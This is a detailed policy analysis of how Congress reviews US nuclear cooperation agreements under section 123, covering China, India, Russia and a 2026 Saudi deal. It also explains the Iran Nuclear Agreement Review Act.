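Congress can instead reject an agreement, or attach conditions to it, through an ordinary bill or an amendment to a spending bill. The limits on debate then don't apply, and the president can still veto the bill.

### Exempted agreements

If an agreement fails one of the nine conditions, the president can exempt it from that condition if he determines that enforcing the condition would seriously harm nonproliferation or endanger American security. An exempted agreement takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. The expedited procedure still applies in the Senate, but the House can stop the agreement by never holding a vote.

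A president therefore needs only 34 senators to sustain a veto if he says that his agreement meets every condition, but he needs majorities in both houses to approve it if he admits that it falls short. The president makes this judgement first, so he has a strong reason to find that the agreement complies. As of 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service, every 123 agreement in force had gone through without a presidential exemption. India's agreement needed an exemption, but Congress provided it in a separate law.

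### China, 1981 to 1985

American and Chinese officials began negotiating in 1981. China opposed the NPT at the time, and the United States suspected it of helping Pakistan build a bomb. Kan and Holt (2007), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, describe a long argument over American consent to reprocessing, which China regarded as an infringement of its sovereignty. In April 1984 Ronald Reagan watched officials initial the text during his visit to China and said he was "particularly proud" of it. He sent it to Congress 15 months later. In the meantime, Senator Alan Cranston reported that Chinese technicians had been at a suspected Pakistani weapons site, and American officials sought further assurances.

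The agreement that Reagan submitted on 24 July 1985 required less of China than earlier agreements had required of other countries. According to Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, China had "adamantly refused" IAEA safeguards on American exports. The agreement instead provided for visits and exchanges of information, with the details to be settled later. The two governments promised to seek an arrangement on reprocessing and to consider requests favourably, which left some doubt about whether the United States could refuse. The NRC's acting chairman told Reagan in a classified memo that the agreement complied with the law, but that he would have preferred a clear statement of American consent rights. He also noticed a clause, new to such agreements, that could limit how later acts of Congress affected the cooperation.

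China's promises not to help other countries get nuclear weapons were another weak point. The American negotiator, Richard Kennedy, had reportedly written down his own understanding of them, and no Chinese official had signed it. Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who opposed the agreement for the next 13 years, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Chinese had reportedly "nodded their assent".

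Markey argued mainly that Reagan had used the wrong procedure. Reagan had submitted the agreement without exempting it from any of section 123's requirements, but Markey thought it failed those on safeguards and on consent to reprocessing. He introduced a resolution asking Reagan to withdraw the agreement and resubmit it as an exempted one, which Congress would have had to vote to approve. Congress chose another course. Adelman and the NRC both thought the agreement was legal, though the NRC's reservations suggest that the question was close.

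Stephen Solarz, a New York Democrat, asked what the United States had to lose, since China already had nuclear weapons and could help others build them without American reactors. Markey replied that the United States could hardly hold Pakistan, India or South Africa to a standard it had waived for China, and that Congress had to choose between nonproliferation and "selective proliferation". Solarz had the better argument about China's own arsenal, because power reactors would have added little to it. Markey's concern about other countries was harder to answer, especially as Britain, a close ally with nuclear weapons, had accepted safeguards in its own nuclear cooperation with the United States.

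### The conditions Congress attached

Several members wanted to require inspections modelled on the IAEA's. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, introduced a Senate bill to do this, and Edward Feighan introduced one in the House. The administration opposed both. Glenn also got the Senate to add a similar requirement to a spending bill, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it.

Congress settled on a joint resolution that approved the agreement but postponed its use. Before the NRC could license any export, the president had to certify that:

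- the arrangements for visits and information would be effective in ensuring peaceful use;
- China had given more information about its nonproliferation policy, and nothing known about its conduct triggered the existing ban on nuclear exports to countries that spread nuclear weapons;
- the promise to consider reprocessing requests favourably did not oblige the United States to say yes.

He also had to send Congress a report on China's nonproliferation record and then wait 30 days of continuous session. The resolution made every export subject to American law at the time of export, which dealt with the clause that had worried the NRC. It also declared that the agreement set no precedent for others, but China did not have to sign anything new. Howard Wolpe of Michigan objected that Congress was trying to repair a deficient agreement by attaching its own interpretation.

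The Senate passed the resolution by voice vote on 21 November 1985, and the House by 307 to 112 on 11 December. The administration had accepted the conditions in committee, and Reagan signed the resolution on 16 December as Public Law 99-183. A veto would probably have let the agreement take effect without conditions, unless Congress overrode it. Reagan noted that the resolution assigned the decision to certify "exclusively to the President". The agreement took effect two weeks after he signed, but no exports could follow until a president made the required certification.

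### Twelve years without exports

Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush ever made the certification. After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, the House voted 418 to 0 for sanctions that included limits on nuclear cooperation. The Senate backed its own version by 81 to 10. The resulting law, which took effect in February 1990, suspended cooperation until the president made the 1985 certifications and also certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping other countries to get nuclear weapons. He also had to report either that China had made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension was in the national interest.

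Congress was only partly responsible for the delay. Reagan could have certified at any time before he left office. In 1998 Bill Clinton told Congress that the United States had decided not to go ahead because of continuing questions about Chinese contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme. But the law required a president to vouch for China's conduct in a formal document, which Markey and others would then search for flaws. Without that requirement, the administration could have started licensing exports in 1986.

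The certification also gave Clinton something to offer China, which wanted the agreement to begin operating. American reactor builders, who saw a market worth as much as $50 billion, also lobbied for it. In October 1997, just before a summit in Washington, China joined a group of nuclear suppliers that coordinates export controls and promised in writing to start no new nuclear projects in Iran. At the summit, Clinton announced that he would move ahead with the agreement. China had other reasons to improve its record, and had already joined the NPT in 1992, but the timing suggests that the conditions helped secure the promise about Iran.

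Congress objected but did not stop Clinton. Sixty-two members had written to him that July asking him not to certify. On 5 November the House voted 393 to 29 to lengthen the final review from 30 days to 120 and add an expedited procedure, but the bill did not become law in time. Clinton certified on 12 January 1998 and waived the Tiananmen suspension on grounds of national interest. The 30 days of session ended on 18 March with no legislation to block him, almost 13 years after Reagan submitted the agreement.

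Even then, trade began slowly. The Department of Energy reportedly held up 16 applications to transfer technology because China would not give a general promise not to pass it on, and the two governments agreed on a procedure only in September 2003. In 2005 the House voted 313 to 114 to stop the Export-Import Bank, a government lender, from financing nuclear projects in China, but the provision was again dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Westinghouse, an American company that was by then mostly Japanese-owned, signed a contract for four reactors in July 2007.

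### The renewal in 2015

The 1985 agreement with China was due to expire at the end of 2015, and Barack Obama submitted a 30-year replacement on 21 April of that year. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the replacement allowed China to reprocess American-supplied fuel at sites open to IAEA safeguards, subject to further arrangements on security. The two countries had never agreed such terms under the 1985 agreement. The new agreement also included closer tracking of material and a procedure for approving technology transfers. Either country could end it with a year's notice.

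The objections had changed since 1985, and some concerned plutonium. A paper from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a think tank, questioned whether inspectors would give timely warning if China diverted a large amount of plutonium from its civil plants to weapons. The Congressional Research Service thought such a diversion improbable, because China had made its weapons plutonium in dedicated military reactors and no country had used reactors of the American type for that purpose.

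The worry about technology was harder to dismiss. Westinghouse had agreed to transfer its reactor design so that Chinese companies could eventually build the plants themselves, and China was already planning to export a larger version. The design's unusual sealed pumps might also be useful in nuclear submarines. The administration itself said in its proliferation statement that China was strengthening its military by acquiring foreign technology and integrating its civilian and military industries, so all Chinese users of American technology needed "close scrutiny". The main protection against misuse was the Chinese government's assurance that the technology would be used only for peaceful purposes.

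Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said in May that senators might want to attach conditions, as Congress had in 1985, but they attached none. On 15 July two Republican senators, Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton, introduced a resolution of disapproval. It moved automatically from the committee to the Senate's calendar, but nobody brought it to a vote. The review ended on 31 July, and the agreement could then take effect.

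In 1985 Congress passed a law setting conditions for the agreement with China, and they took 12 years to satisfy. In 2015 it let a more permissive agreement through without a vote, although China had become a much stronger rival. By then American companies had contracts in China, and the nuclear industry was warning that Americans would lose jobs if cooperation lapsed.

### India, 2005 to 2008

India's case shows how the process works when Congress must vote to approve an agreement. India had refused to join the NPT, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device that it called "peaceful". The United States had supplied heavy water, which some reactors need, for one of India's research reactors. Congress responded with a 1978 law that made safeguards at every facility a condition of nuclear exports to countries other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

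The law soon affected the reactor fuel that the United States had been supplying to India's Tarapur power station. In 1980 the NRC refused to license two more shipments, but President Jimmy Carter authorised them by executive order. Because the Supreme Court had not yet ended the legislative veto, the two houses could have blocked the shipments without Carter's signature. The House voted to do so, but the Senate resolution failed by 46 to 48 (Kerr 2008, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). American nuclear exports to India then stopped.

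On 18 July 2005 George W. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced that they would restore full civil nuclear cooperation. Bush wanted a closer partnership with India, and his officials told senators that India had made nuclear trade the central issue. Jim Leach, an Iowa Republican, said he knew of no member of Congress who opposed warmer relations with India, but of few who were pushing for the promise of nuclear cooperation. India still kept part of its nuclear programme closed to inspectors, so an agreement could not meet the conditions of section 123. In March 2006 the administration proposed a bill to make an exception for India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-India Nuclear Cooperation* (2006).

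Congress passed its own version, the Hyde Act, that December. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation With India* (2007) records a vote of 330 to 59 in the House, and the Senate agreed by unanimous consent. The act let the president waive the requirement for safeguards at every facility and related limits on exports, but it set two further conditions.

The president first had to determine that seven conditions had been met (Kerr 2009, *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*). India had to produce a credible plan to separate its civilian and military facilities, and make substantial progress on an agreement giving inspectors wider powers. It also had to support a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons, support efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and adopt international export controls. The IAEA's board had to approve a safeguards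 agreement with India. The last condition involved the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had created in response to India's 1974 test and whose members coordinate limits on nuclear exports. The group had to make an exception for India by consensus, so any member government could have blocked the deal.

Congress then had to approve the finished agreement in a second law. The suppliers group made its exception on 6 September 2008, and Bush submitted the agreement four days later. Congress planned to finish for the year on 26 September, but the ordinary procedure required 30 days of consultation and then hearings before any vote. Under that procedure, the agreement might well have had to wait for a new Congress and a new president.

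Instead, Congress used the law approving the agreement to waive the waiting period. The House passed it by 298 to 117 on 27 September 2008. The Senate passed it by 86 to 13 on 1 October, more than the two-thirds majority a treaty needs. Bush signed it on 8 October, and the agreement entered into force on 6 December.

The second law also barred the NRC from licensing exports until the president certified that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that the facilities India had declared to the IAEA broadly matched its separation plan. It gave Congress 30 days of session to disapprove any later arrangement for India to reprocess American fuel. Congress did not disapprove the arrangement that the two governments signed in July 2010. The law also required presidents to keep the two foreign affairs committees informed of negotiations on new 123 agreements with any country.

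At the end of 2009 the president still had not made the certifications. American companies were also reluctant to sell to India until it joined an international convention on liability for nuclear accidents.

An agreement with a friendly country can face a harder test in Congress than one with an adversary. Section 123 sorts countries mainly by their status under the NPT and the promises they make, regardless of whether they are rivals of the United States. India was a democracy that Bush was courting as a partner, yet its agreement needed two laws and seven determinations. The agreement with China, a communist state suspected of helping Pakistan to build a bomb, would have taken effect in 1985 without any vote.

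### Russia, 2008 to 2011

Russia's nuclear trade with Iran had long been the main obstacle to a US-Russian agreement. American officials became more willing to negotiate after Russia agreed to take back the used fuel from the reactor it was building at Bushehr, in Iran. The two governments signed an agreement on 6 May 2008. It needed no exemption, and Bush sent it to Congress a week later.

Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval the next day. In July the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill modelled on the conditional approval for China. It would have barred the NRC from licensing exports until the president certified that Russia was not passing sensitive weapons technology to Iran and was cooperating on sanctions against Iran. Even before the events in Georgia, the Congressional Research Service thought congressional approval was uncertain.

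Bush was also short of time. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on the agreement on 12 June, the count had reached only 19 days. The table shows how the count progressed, based on the Congressional Research Service's calculation.

| Date in 2008 | Days of continuous session | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 0 | Bush submits the agreement |
| 22 May | 9 | The House leaves for a holiday |
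| 3 June | 10 | The House returns |
| 24 June | 31 | The 60-day review begins |
| 26 June | 33 | The House leaves for Independence Day |
| 8 July | 34 | Both houses are back |
| 1 August | 58 | The summer break begins |
| 8 September | 59 | The House returns |
| 26 September | 77 | Planned end of the session |

The Senate held pro forma sessions during the summer break but the House did not, so the 90-day count paused for more than five weeks. If the House had also held them, the 90 days would have ended on 2 September and the agreement could have taken effect.

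After Russian forces entered Georgia during the war of August 2008, some members of Congress called on Bush to withdraw the agreement. On 8 September he rescinded his determination that it would promote American security, which left Congress with nothing to review. No president had done this before, and the Atomic Energy Act has no procedure for it. His message left open the possibility of resubmitting the agreement if circumstances changed.

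Bush lost little by withdrawing the agreement with Russia, because the review period still had 31 days to run and the session was due to end after another 18. Congress did sit for longer than planned that autumn, as the vote on India shows, but an agreement with Russia would have been an obvious target so soon after the war. The review was already difficult, and the war meant that the administration no longer wanted to win it.

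Obama submitted the agreement again on 10 May 2010. He told Congress that Georgia was no longer an obstacle and that Russia was cooperating enough on Iran to justify the agreement. He cited Russian support for new United Nations sanctions on Iran. Russia later cancelled the sale of an air defence system to Tehran. Markey introduced another resolution of disapproval, as did Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, the senior Republican on the House committee, but neither passed.

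The Republicans won the House in the November elections, which put Ros-Lehtinen in line to chair the committee. A few days later Rojansky (2010), in *Lots of Russia Items on U.S. Congress Agenda*, put the count at 75 days and expected the outgoing House to meet for only a few more days. In that case the agreement would have lapsed, and Obama would have had to submit it again to the new Congress.

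The outgoing Congress stayed in session longer than Rojansky expected, and the 90 days ended on 8 December 2010, almost seven months after Obama submitted the agreement (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *U.S.-Russian 123 agreement on nuclear cooperation passes U.S. Congress*, 2010). The review of the Chinese renewal in 2015 took little more than three months. The Russian agreement entered into force on 11 January 2011. If the count had restarted in the new Congress, Ros-Lehtinen could have held hostile hearings and pressed for conditions, but the Democrats still had a majority in the Senate, and Obama could have vetoed her resolution.

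## The nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia in 2026

In July 2026 the United States signed a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia, and by early December Congress was close to the end of its 90-day review. Saudi Arabia is an American partner and a member of the NPT, but its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The agreement could lead the United States to build a uranium enrichment plant in the kingdom. The United States has never before supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

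Donald Trump submitted the agreement without exempting it from any of section 123's nine conditions, so it takes effect unless Congress enacts a law blocking it.

### Reactors and enrichment

The United States and Saudi Arabia had talked about a nuclear agreement for more than a decade. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement and has reviewed most of the documents sent to Congress, earlier attempts stalled because Saudi Arabia would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or accept the IAEA's more intrusive inspections. The Trump administration dropped both demands.

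The agreement lasts 30 years, and either country can end it with a year's notice. Even after it ended, the main controls would apply for as long as the material and equipment it covers remained in either country, according to a summary of Trump's letter to Congress in i24NEWS's *The Kingdom strongly supports the non-proliferation of weapons* (2026).

Trump has promoted the agreement as good for American industry. It envisages a project worth tens of billions of dollars with reactors designed by Westinghouse, which sold four to China in 2007, according to Reuters' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026). The sales are not certain, because Saudi Arabia promises only to buy from "qualified suppliers", which can include any company that both governments accept. It had already sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South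 Korean companies. George W. Bush's administration also predicted reactor sales when it negotiated with India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since that agreement took effect in 2008.

Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most reactor fuel contains less than 5 percent, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent. The agreement sets out a series of steps that could bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia:

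1. Once the agreement is in force, the two governments begin a two-year joint study of whether enrichment in the kingdom would be commercially viable.
2. After the study, they can agree in writing to allow enrichment up to 5 percent.
3. After a second study, they can raise the limit to 20 percent.

The last step worries opponents most, because enriching uranium to 20 percent is most of the work of enriching it to 90 percent. *Saudi Nuclear Deal Raises Concern Over Diluted U.S. Nonproliferation Standards* (2026), from FDD, a think tank that usually favours a hard line on Iran, calls this a notable loosening of decades of American practice.

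The agreement does not settle who would build or run an enrichment plant. Press reports describe a "black box", a plant that Americans would build and operate without giving Saudi staff access to the centrifuges. The Arms Control Association doubts this would keep the technology secret. Saudi regulators might need details of the plant to license it, and the kingdom could seize the plant if relations broke down.

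*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could still enrich uranium after ten years, on its own or with another supplier, if the study comes out against an American-built plant. If that report is right, the study will determine when the kingdom can start enriching and with whose help, but will not rule enrichment out.

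Other partners have accepted tighter limits. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up both enrichment and reprocessing, terms that American officials call the "gold standard". South Korea's agreement allows enrichment below 20 percent if a joint commission approves, but not with American technology. The Emirates can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms, so the Saudi agreement may weaken theirs too.

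### Inspections at selected sites

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, inspectors go only where there is nuclear material. In the early 1990s it emerged that Iraq and North Korea had secretly worked on nuclear weapons despite such agreements. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors visit places such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines, and follow up suspicions about undeclared sites. So far 144 countries have ratified one.

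Saudi Arabia refuses to adopt the protocol. It has instead signed a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States, under which IAEA inspectors would monitor "covered sites", where the two countries work together. Inspectors could enter these at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they were already there, and take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia would also have to give the IAEA a ten-year plan for its fuel programme. The IAEA's board must approve the arrangement before any cooperation can start.

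These rules are stricter than the standard ones, but they apply only to the covered sites. Inspectors could not use them to visit a uranium mine that Saudi Arabia ran alone, or a workshop where Saudi engineers built centrifuges without handling uranium. If a visit to a covered site left a question unanswered, the two governments would be required only to consult the IAEA about how to resolve it.

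The administration's unclassified proliferation assessment says the arrangement gives "added confidence against the possible diversion of material". That is a fair claim about material taken from a known plant, but it does not address the risk of a secret plant, which was the reason for the Additional Protocol. The assessment calls the crown prince's remarks about a bomb "concerning" but notes that Saudi Arabia has repeatedly committed itself to the NPT. The Arms Control Association says there is no evidence that the kingdom has broken the treaty.

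### Trump's demand about Israel

Trump formally approved the agreement on 16 July. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, signed it on 20 July, and the Saudi energy minister signed two days later. On 23 July Trump wrote on social media that it "will be approved, but is totally subject to Saudi Arabia joining" the Abraham Accords, the 2020 framework under which the Emirates, Bahrain and other countries recognised Israel.

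The agreement contains no such condition, and Trump sent it to Congress a month later without adding one. White House officials still insist that cooperation will go ahead only if Saudi Arabia joins, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. Saudi officials have avoided disputing this in public.

Trump can enforce the condition for now without having it in writing. His administration could refuse to authorise transfers of technical knowledge, or to sign the further written agreement required for enrichment. But the condition would not bind a later president, and Trump could drop it without asking Congress. A senator who supported the agreement to secure Saudi recognition of Israel would therefore be relying entirely on Trump's word.

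In *Congress Must Carefully Review U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Agreement* (2026), AIPAC, the largest pro-Israel lobbying group, pointed out other differences between Trump's statements and the agreement. It noted that he had promised "no enrichment" in Saudi Arabia and the highest standard of inspections, and that the agreement provides for neither.

### The condition in the 2020 defence act

Some members of Congress had tried to prevent an agreement like this one. As senators, Marco Rubio and Edward Markey wrote a bill that would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and give up enrichment and reprocessing, but it did not pass. Rubio is now secretary of state, and he and Wright sent Trump the joint memorandum that accompanied the agreement.

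Congress did enact a weaker rule in the annual defence act for 2020. It bars the president from sending Congress the proliferation assessment required for the review of a 123 agreement if the other country has no Additional Protocol in force. The president can waive this rule by reporting to the relevant committees how the agreement would advance American security and not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association dates Trump's report on Saudi Arabia to around 24 November 2025, a week after he and the crown prince announced a framework for the agreement.

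The 2020 rule gave Congress nine months' warning that the agreement would not include the protocol. The rule did not give Congress any more power to stop the agreement, because the president can meet the condition by writing a report that nobody has to approve. That November, the leaders of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Republican Jim Risch and Democrat Jeanne Shaheen, had both said any agreement should meet the gold standard, but Trump approved one that did not.

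### The review in Congress

Trump's letter submitting the agreement to the speaker of the House is dated 24 August 2026, and the Congressional Record noted its arrival on 27 August. The agreement, the bilateral safeguards agreement and one version of the proliferation assessment are unclassified. The administration also gave Congress a classified version of the assessment, as the law requires, and two side letters that remain secret. One letter is reportedly about preference for American suppliers. The Arms Control Association suspects that the letters also cover the "black box" plant and the ten-year wait, so some of the most important terms may not be public.

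In a 30 November brief urging the Senate to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association wrote that Congress had held no public hearings on it.

Some Republicans had doubts about the agreement. John Kennedy of Louisiana said he was not comfortable with it, given the renewed war with Iran: "We're bombing a country to keep them from getting a nuclear weapon" (Cleary (2026), in *Republican Lawmaker Breaks Ranks With Trump Over U.S.-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Deal*). John Barrasso of Wyoming warned that the agreement could make it harder to persuade Iran to stop enriching uranium.

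In mid-September, House Democrats proposed a measure to block the agreement (ABC News, *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*, 2026). The measure had little chance of a vote because Republicans controlled the House schedule and section 123 does not force a House vote.

Opponents had a better chance of getting a vote in the Senate because of its expedited procedure. On 15 October Markey and Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a joint resolution of disapproval. The Foreign Relations Committee could hold it for 45 days, so it could reach the floor after 29 November, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Merkley's office. On 1 December the two senators said they expected a vote late that week or early the next. No result had been reported as of 5 December.

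Reuters thought the resolution was unlikely to pass both houses, which Republicans control until January. Even if it passed, it would probably be too late to block the agreement. Ninety calendar days from 24 August would have ended on 22 November, but the count stops during breaks in the session, so the review was due to end around 13 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* reported that the Senate would vote before then. If both houses had passed the resolution on Friday 4 December, Trump could have waited until 16 December to veto it, by which time the agreement could already have taken effect.

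Merkley and Markey could have avoided this problem by introducing their resolution in early September, which would have made it ready for the floor by late October. They would still have needed 67 senators to override a veto. They said they wanted members of Congress to go on record, and a vote in December does that as well as one in October.

Congress can still affect the timing by adjourning. If the count did not reach 90 days before this Congress ends in early January, the full review would start again under the new Democratic majorities, according to the executive branch's own reading of the law. In 2010 the agreement with Russia avoided a restart by less than a month.

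### Reject the agreement or tighten it

The Arms Control Association wants the Senate to reject the agreement outright. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department nonproliferation official, argues in Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) for approving it while taking steps to limit the risk of proliferation. Other critics would prefer rejection but would accept conditions. In September, 24 nonproliferation experts urged Congress in a letter to "oppose or condition" the agreement.

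Supporters often argue that if the United States refuses to help Saudi Arabia, Russia or China will, with fewer safeguards. This is plausible for reactors, since the kingdom has asked state companies from both countries, among others, to bid. It is less convincing for enrichment technology, which neither country has supplied to the kingdom, although both already cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Russia also has a commercial reason not to supply it, because it prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their whole working lives.

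Russia and China also belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Under the group's guidelines since 2011, members should supply enrichment technology only to countries that have an Additional Protocol or, until they do, suitable safeguards agreed with the IAEA. The United States pushed for these guidelines, which are not binding. The Arms Control Association fears that an American exception for Saudi Arabia would encourage other suppliers to make their own.

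The association's case is weaker on what would follow a rejection. The NPT allows Saudi Arabia to enrich uranium under ordinary safeguards, so it could still legally do so if Congress blocked the agreement, and the stricter inspections at covered sites would be lost. Whether rejection would be worth that loss depends on whether the kingdom would later accept the Additional Protocol to get American reactors. It has refused for more than a decade, but further pressure might work, since it agreed in 2024 to replace an outdated safeguards arrangement after resisting the IAEA's requests for years.

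Conditions avoid some of this dilemma, because the United States could compete for the reactor contracts without supplying enrichment technology. Saudi Arabia might still reject such terms and buy its reactors elsewhere.

### What the new Congress can do

Merkley and Markey have promised to keep trying to stop the agreement or add restrictions once Democrats control both houses in January. If the agreement is in force by then, Congress will no longer be able to disapprove it under section 123 but will have other options.

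Congress could pass a law setting conditions on exports, as it did for China in 1985. For example, the law could bar export licences until Saudi Arabia adopts the Additional Protocol. The law could also give Congress a period to disapprove any enrichment arrangement, like the one it secured over reprocessing in India. Such a bill would have no expedited procedure, so it would need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto it. Reagan accepted the conditions on China while Congress could still try to block the agreement. Trump would have less reason to compromise over an agreement already in force.

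Opponents would have more leverage if they put the conditions in a spending bill or the annual defence act, because Trump would have to veto the whole bill to avoid them. Congress has done this before, limiting the use of certain funds to support nuclear exports to Saudi Arabia until the 2025 budget year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. The Arms Control Association expects American reactors to cost more than Russian or South Korean ones. If so, restrictions on government loans could matter a good deal.

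Committee chairs can also hold the public hearings that this Congress did not, and press the administration to release the side letters. Neither step requires 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature.

The joint study gives opponents some time. If it starts in December 2026 and takes the full two years, it will end about a month before Trump leaves office in January 2029. The next president may therefore be the one who decides on the written agreement that would allow enrichment, and could refuse it without a vote in Congress.

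## The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act in 2015 and 2026

Congress passed INARA in May 2015, while Barack Obama's administration was negotiating limits on Iran's nuclear programme. Like section 123, the act lets the president go ahead with an agreement unless Congress objects in time. But while section 123 lets Congress stop the agreement itself, INARA lets it stop only the sanctions relief that the president has promised Iran.

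In September 2015, majorities in both houses opposed Barack Obama's nuclear deal with Iran but could not pass a bill to block it. In June 2026, Donald Trump's administration eased sanctions under a new agreement with Iran four days after sending Congress the text, without waiting for the 30-day review.

### The 2015 deal

Iran reached the deal, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, on 14 July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of the enriched uranium during that time. It also agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by about two thirds for ten years.

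Iran carried out its first steps within six months. It dismantled much of its nuclear infrastructure and shipped 98 percent of its enriched uranium abroad, according to *Time to Repeal INARA and Move Forward with the Iran MoU* (2026), published in the online law and policy journal Just Security. Iran also poured concrete into the core of a reactor that could have made plutonium for weapons. In January 2016, after the IAEA verified this work, the United States and the European Union suspended their nuclear-related secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. Most primary sanctions, which restrict Americans' dealings with Iran, stayed in place.

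According to *A Sheep in Wolf's Clothing* (Jonas and Davidson, 2022), a law review article highly critical of INARA, Obama made the deal a political commitment because he did not expect Congress to approve it in any form. Republicans would have defeated a treaty, and enough prominent Democrats had doubts that even a congressional-executive agreement might have failed. So nobody signed the document, which described each side's steps as "voluntary measures".

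Obama could keep his side of the deal without a vote because Congress had written waivers into its sanctions laws. A president only had to find that it was in the national interest to suspend the main statutory sanctions for a few months, but to end them for good he had to certify that Iran had stopped supporting terrorism and had dismantled its ballistic missiles and any nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Obama issued waivers and renewed them as they ran out. He also revoked several executive orders and took companies and individuals off the Treasury's blacklist.

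### From an open letter to a law

On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators sent an open letter to Iran's leaders. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who organised it, had been in the Senate for two months. The senators wrote that the next president could revoke any deal Congress had not approved "with the stroke of a pen", and that future Congresses could change its terms. Obama accused them of making common cause with Iran's hardliners. Two days after the letter, his secretary of state, John Kerry, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the administration was not negotiating a legally binding plan, so Congress would have no terms to modify.

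The senators were right that a later president could easily abandon the deal, but warning Iran of this gave the Senate no say in the deal. Bob Corker of Tennessee, the committee's Republican chairman, was one of seven Republicans who did not sign the letter. His own bill would require the president to submit any deal for review, and he needed Democrats to support it.

Corker's first version gave Congress 60 days to review an agreement and required the president to certify that Iran was not backing terrorism against Americans. Obama threatened to veto it. In April, Corker and Ben Cardin, the committee's senior Democrat, cut the review to 30 days and softened the terrorism provision. The committee approved the new version 19 to 0, and the White House said Obama would sign it.

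Some Republicans wanted any deal to be treated as a treaty, which would have required 67 votes in the Senate. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin proposed an amendment to do this, but the Senate rejected the amendment by 39 to 57. It then passed the act by 98 to 1 on 7 May. Cotton cast the only vote against, because he thought a nuclear agreement with an adversary should go to the Senate as a treaty. The House passed the act by 400 to 25 a week later, and Obama signed it on 22 May.

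### What the act requires

The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act (INARA) covers any agreement "related to the nuclear program of Iran" under which the United States commits to do something. It applies "regardless of the form it takes" and explicitly includes political commitments, so a president cannot avoid it by leaving a deal unsigned or non-binding.

Within five days of reaching an agreement, the president must send Congress:

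- the text, with all annexes, side agreements and related documents;
- a report from the secretary of state on whether the United States can verify Iran's compliance and whether the IAEA is able to do its part;
- his own certification that the agreement meets American nonproliferation goals and does not endanger the country's security.

Congress then has 30 days to review the agreement. During that time, the president may not waive, suspend or reduce statutory sanctions on Iran. If Congress passes a resolution of disapproval, this ban continues for up to 12 more days while the president decides whether to veto it. If he does, the ban lasts another 10 days so that Congress can try to override the veto.

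These are calendar days, whereas the count under section 123 stops when Congress is away. The review would last 60 days only if Obama submitted a deal between 10 July and 7 September 2015, when Congress would be away for much of the time. Jonas and Davidson point out that because the exception names those dates, a later president could submit an agreement at the start of an August recess, and most of the review would pass while Congress was away.

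A review can end in three ways, which the Congressional Research Service's *Possible U.S.-Iran Agreement* (2026) sets out:

| What Congress does | Effect on sanctions relief |
|---|---|
| Enacts a joint resolution of approval | The president can begin relief at once |
| Enacts a joint resolution of disapproval | The president cannot give relief from statutory sanctions under the agreement |
| Enacts neither | The president can begin relief when the review ends |

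Disapproval takes away the president's power to grant the relief from statutory sanctions that he promised, but it does not void the agreement or stop him from keeping his other promises. If Congress had enacted a disapproval in 2015, the European Union could still have lifted its own sanctions. But Iran would have had little reason to honour a deal under which American law still punished foreign banks and oil buyers.

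INARA has no expedited procedure for the vote on disapproval, so a committee can hold the resolution and 41 senators can filibuster it. Two groups that favour a hard line on Iran wrongly described the vote as expedited: the Jewish Institute for National Security of America (JINSA), in *Uncertifiable and Illegal, but Probably Unstoppable* (Misztal, 2026), and FDD Action, in its *Policy Alert* (2026). The Congressional Research Service finds no special procedure for the vote.

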